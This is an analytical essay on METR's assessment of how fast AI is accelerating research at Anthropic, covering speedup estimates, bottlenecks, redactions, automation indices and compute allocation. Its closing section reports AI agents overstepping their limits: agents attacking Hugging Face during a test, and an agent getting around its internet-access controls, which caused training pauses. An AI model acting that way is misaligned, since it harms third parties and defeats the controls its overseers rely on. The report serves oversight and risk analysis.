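| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR) |

METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

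Reasoning models could explain some of the acceleration as well. Epoch AI found that models trained to reason at length made a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, 11 months into METR's 19-month comparison period. Suppose the company's rate of progress rose from 1 to 2.5 in that month and never changed again. The average over the comparison period would be

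(11 × 1 + 8 × 2.5) / 19 = 1.63

Progress after October 2025 would then look 1.5 times as fast as before (2.5/1.63), even though nothing had changed that month. Counting the one-off jump would raise the average and shrink this effect. The calculation is crude because Epoch AI's finding covers the whole industry, but it agrees with METR's own warning that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

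### How much of it AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute may still have kept growing at its old rate, and Anthropic also hired more staff. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. So the doubling is not yet self-sustaining acceleration, which would have to happen without growth in chips or staff. It also does not show whether each ECI point now raises research effort by the 15 per cent that the growth model requires.

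METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff do not agree on the share. If the company's pace has doubled and the 80 per cent figure is right, other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times its old level, so AI's extra help makes the company about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2/1.2).

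Employees report much larger gains in their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji reactions, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the result as very weak evidence.

METR guessed in its July note that researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the company's pace. If the same relation holds at higher levels, a 12-fold productivity gain, even if that estimate is accurate, would make research only about four times as fast. By the same relation, the 1.7-fold effect of AI would require only about a 2.5-fold gain in productivity. Either employees overestimate their gains by a factor of four or five, or they lose much of what they gain while waiting for chips and results.

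The same July note also starts from the fact that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree, and his assumption is questionable because code that takes little effort to write tends to get longer.

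In the spring, METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey behind the report was small, its questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people are bad at judging how much they gain from AI. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research before it could do all of it.

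One interview is more informative than the polls because it describes a mechanism. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments when each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more with AI help. Programming time had been scarcer than chips in that researcher's work. AI labour quickly removes this kind of limit, but each added experiment needs computing power, so chips may become the limit instead.

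### No bottleneck in sight, with low confidence

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This finding deserves weight because METR has seen more of the inside of a leading laboratory than any of the modellers and essayists who disagree about data.

However, METR says it is not confident in this conclusion. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic refused a few requests for data, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, ran analyses and commented on the results. It considers them the company's best-informed people on the subject, but both could have overlooked the same things.

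METR's wording also leaves room for a slowdown, because a data shortage that made every improvement take 50% longer would not prevent progress. METR could therefore be right about the next 12 months even if missing data is already slowing Anthropic down. But METR adds that it saw no strongly diminishing returns, and it infers a significant risk of even faster acceleration. Its list of four possible bottlenecks does not include inference, although METR saw what Anthropic spends on running agents.

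AECI may not reveal a shortage of data, because it consists of tasks that a grader can check, and those are the tasks for which a laboratory can most easily build reinforcement learning environments or filter synthetic data. A company could have plenty of data for everything the index measures and still lack it for research taste, or for work whose results take months. METR lists the focus on checkable tasks among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. It also lists reasons it may have underestimated it, including signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, and cases where the index grew more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

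### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them relied on unpublished evidence. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

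Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied the same day in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He writes that he shares many of METR's conclusions and that AI is speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He also promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities.

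His argument for secrecy has some merit. If one change to data generation or inference explains much of the speedup, publishing it would help every competitor. But the argument is weaker for some of what METR saw. For example, competitors would learn little about how to build a better model from the share of research spending that goes to inference, and outsiders could use that figure to test the growth models.

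In August, Anthropic's public risk report gave less detail about the speedup from AI than the private version did. The public report described a marked speedup that had not yet reached twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

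In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An Associated Press report published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

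Anthropic and METR both have mixed incentives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up. Regulators and safety researchers may not, especially after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a slower pace. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR also depends on Anthropic's goodwill for future access.

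METR has since gained more access. In October, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees now have offices, company hardware and access to internal systems, under an arrangement separate from the November assessment. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risk, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. The employees still cannot see model architecture, which is a serious gap for a study of inference because some of the savings with no known limit, such as storing context in less memory, come from changes to the architecture.

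### How researchers read the assessment

METR's conclusion surprised people who follow the subject closely, including its own staff. They had thought a marked acceleration was unlikely because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. Thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

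Tom Davidson has argued that automated research could set off a software intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he shifts strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research sooner, but becomes only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

Davidson thinks the feedback loop's link from ECI to useful AI labour is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in ECI went with a large rise in useful labour. He also thinks that some of the recent progress came from research getting easier, as when reinforcement learning opened up new gains, and that this is mild evidence for a higher return to research. Compute could limit how much extra labour adds to total research effort, but he has changed his view of this link only slightly. He argues that a roughly twofold speedup from extra labour rules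 out the most pessimistic views of compute bottlenecks, but not a bottleneck that appears a little later.

A laboratory could have seen no sign of a bottleneck so far and still be very close to one. In the earlier example, two inputs start out equally important and have an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so more labour alone can never do more than double research effort. If the pace of research is proportional to effort, a laboratory that had reached METR's implied 1.7-fold speedup would have five times its original labour. Another fivefold increase would raise the speedup only to 1.9.

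Davidson also raises the possibility that many new algorithms work only in larger training runs, as some research on past progress suggests. If so, progress would slow sharply once compute stopped growing. The assessment cannot address this because Anthropic's records cover only a period of growing compute. Davidson does count METR's failure to find a bottleneck as some evidence against this possibility.

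In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam doubts that benchmarks show how much real work AI can do. Using data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI, he argues that real work is messier than benchmark tasks and that AI can complete only much shorter pieces of it. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than popular forecasts implied.

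Naam's evidence and METR's are compatible. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result, while OpenAI's gain more slowly on tasks without them. Missing data would produce such a gap. But models can fall short of a steep forecast and still progress quickly. Naam also makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders cannot compare the two kinds of task within one laboratory.

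METR also finds that abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported this on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which covers METR's evaluations of public models.

### Where the computing power and the money go

The economic models require data on how a laboratory divides its resources, but little of this data is public. The only estimate for a whole laboratory, OpenAI's 90 to 10 split between experiments and final training runs in 2024, predates the large-scale use of coding agents. It also does not count inference separately, which may now take up a large share of resources.

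OpenAI's July statement gives the 100-fold growth in internal coding inference's share of research compute, but not its level. For inference to have reached the 51 per cent that the growth model requires in one of its more favourable cases, it would have had to start at about half a per cent. (That threshold refers to spending, which also includes salaries, so the comparison is loose.)

Growth at such a rate has to end soon, whatever the current share. A share that grows 100-fold in six months grows tenfold in three, so one that stood at 10 per cent in July would have taken up all of OpenAI's research compute by October. Until it reaches that limit, the company can add AI labour by taking chips from other research. After that, it would have to get more chips or reduce the compute that inference uses. More efficient inference will therefore probably matter more to a laboratory in the next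 few years than it did in the first half of 2026.

Spending on data is even harder to find, because laboratories do not publish what they pay outside experts and the companies that build training environments. Mercor's reported revenue of roughly $2 billion a year gives a sense of scale, but it covers all of that company's customers and excludes its competitors. It also leaves out the compute that laboratories use to generate their own data, which people can only guess is around 20 per cent of the total. If those guesses are close, synthetic data may well cost a large laboratory more than human data does, and cheaper inference would reduce that larger cost.

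METR saw Anthropic's spending on inference for agents over time and its training compute by area. Publishing these two series as shares, without the absolute amounts, would answer more of the open questions than the acceleration figure does.

### Two ways of counting automation

Laboratories also publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI. Anthropic's index of research automation estimates that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings behind this estimate. Nathan Calvin cites the figure in a criticism of the company reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

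To compare the index with METR's estimate, suppose that the index's 26 per cent is a share of working time, that Claude does its part instantly, and that the other 74 per cent goes no faster than before. The whole would then run 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. METR's estimate implies a larger speedup from AI, of 1.7 times, so a good part of it must come from help with work that people still lead. This agrees with Anthropic's staff, who told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. McCandlish also reads METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

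In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The news site Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

This figure covers only tasks that succeeded. If agents attempt 100 tasks, complete 80 and need help with 60 per cent of those, they finish 32 without help. Anthropic's figure is a share of all its research, and "leading" a piece of work under supervision does not exclude human help. Claude could lead 26 per cent of the work at Anthropic and still need human help as often as OpenAI's agents do. The two figures therefore cannot be used to rank the companies or averaged into a single measure of automation. Each is useful mainly for tracking one company over time, as long as its definition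 stays the same.

Benjamin Todd, a commentator whom thezvi quotes, extended Anthropic's index forward and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is like the work already automated. If laboratories automate the easiest and best-documented tasks first, data will be scarce for more of the remaining work, and the index should rise more slowly. The rise is too recent to show whether it will slow.

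### Work that stops for safety

Safety concerns, rather than missing data or inference cost, interrupted some AI training in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote the same month that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around the controls on its internet access. The company said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

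In each case the company had the tasks, the chips and a working model, but could not trust the model to stay within the limits of the exercise. A single two-week pause is a short delay, about a tenth of the 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues use as the initial doubling time for software efficiency. Pauses that recur as models get stronger would be a growing burden. The data loop could make them more frequent, because the environments that teach a model to do realistic work give it tools, long tasks and sometimes a network connection, and an agent needs much the same things to break out.

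METR's 12-month outlook covers technical limits, not such decisions. Its estimate for October also provides little evidence about the effect of Amodei's appeal for a slower pace, because he made that appeal only on 12 September.
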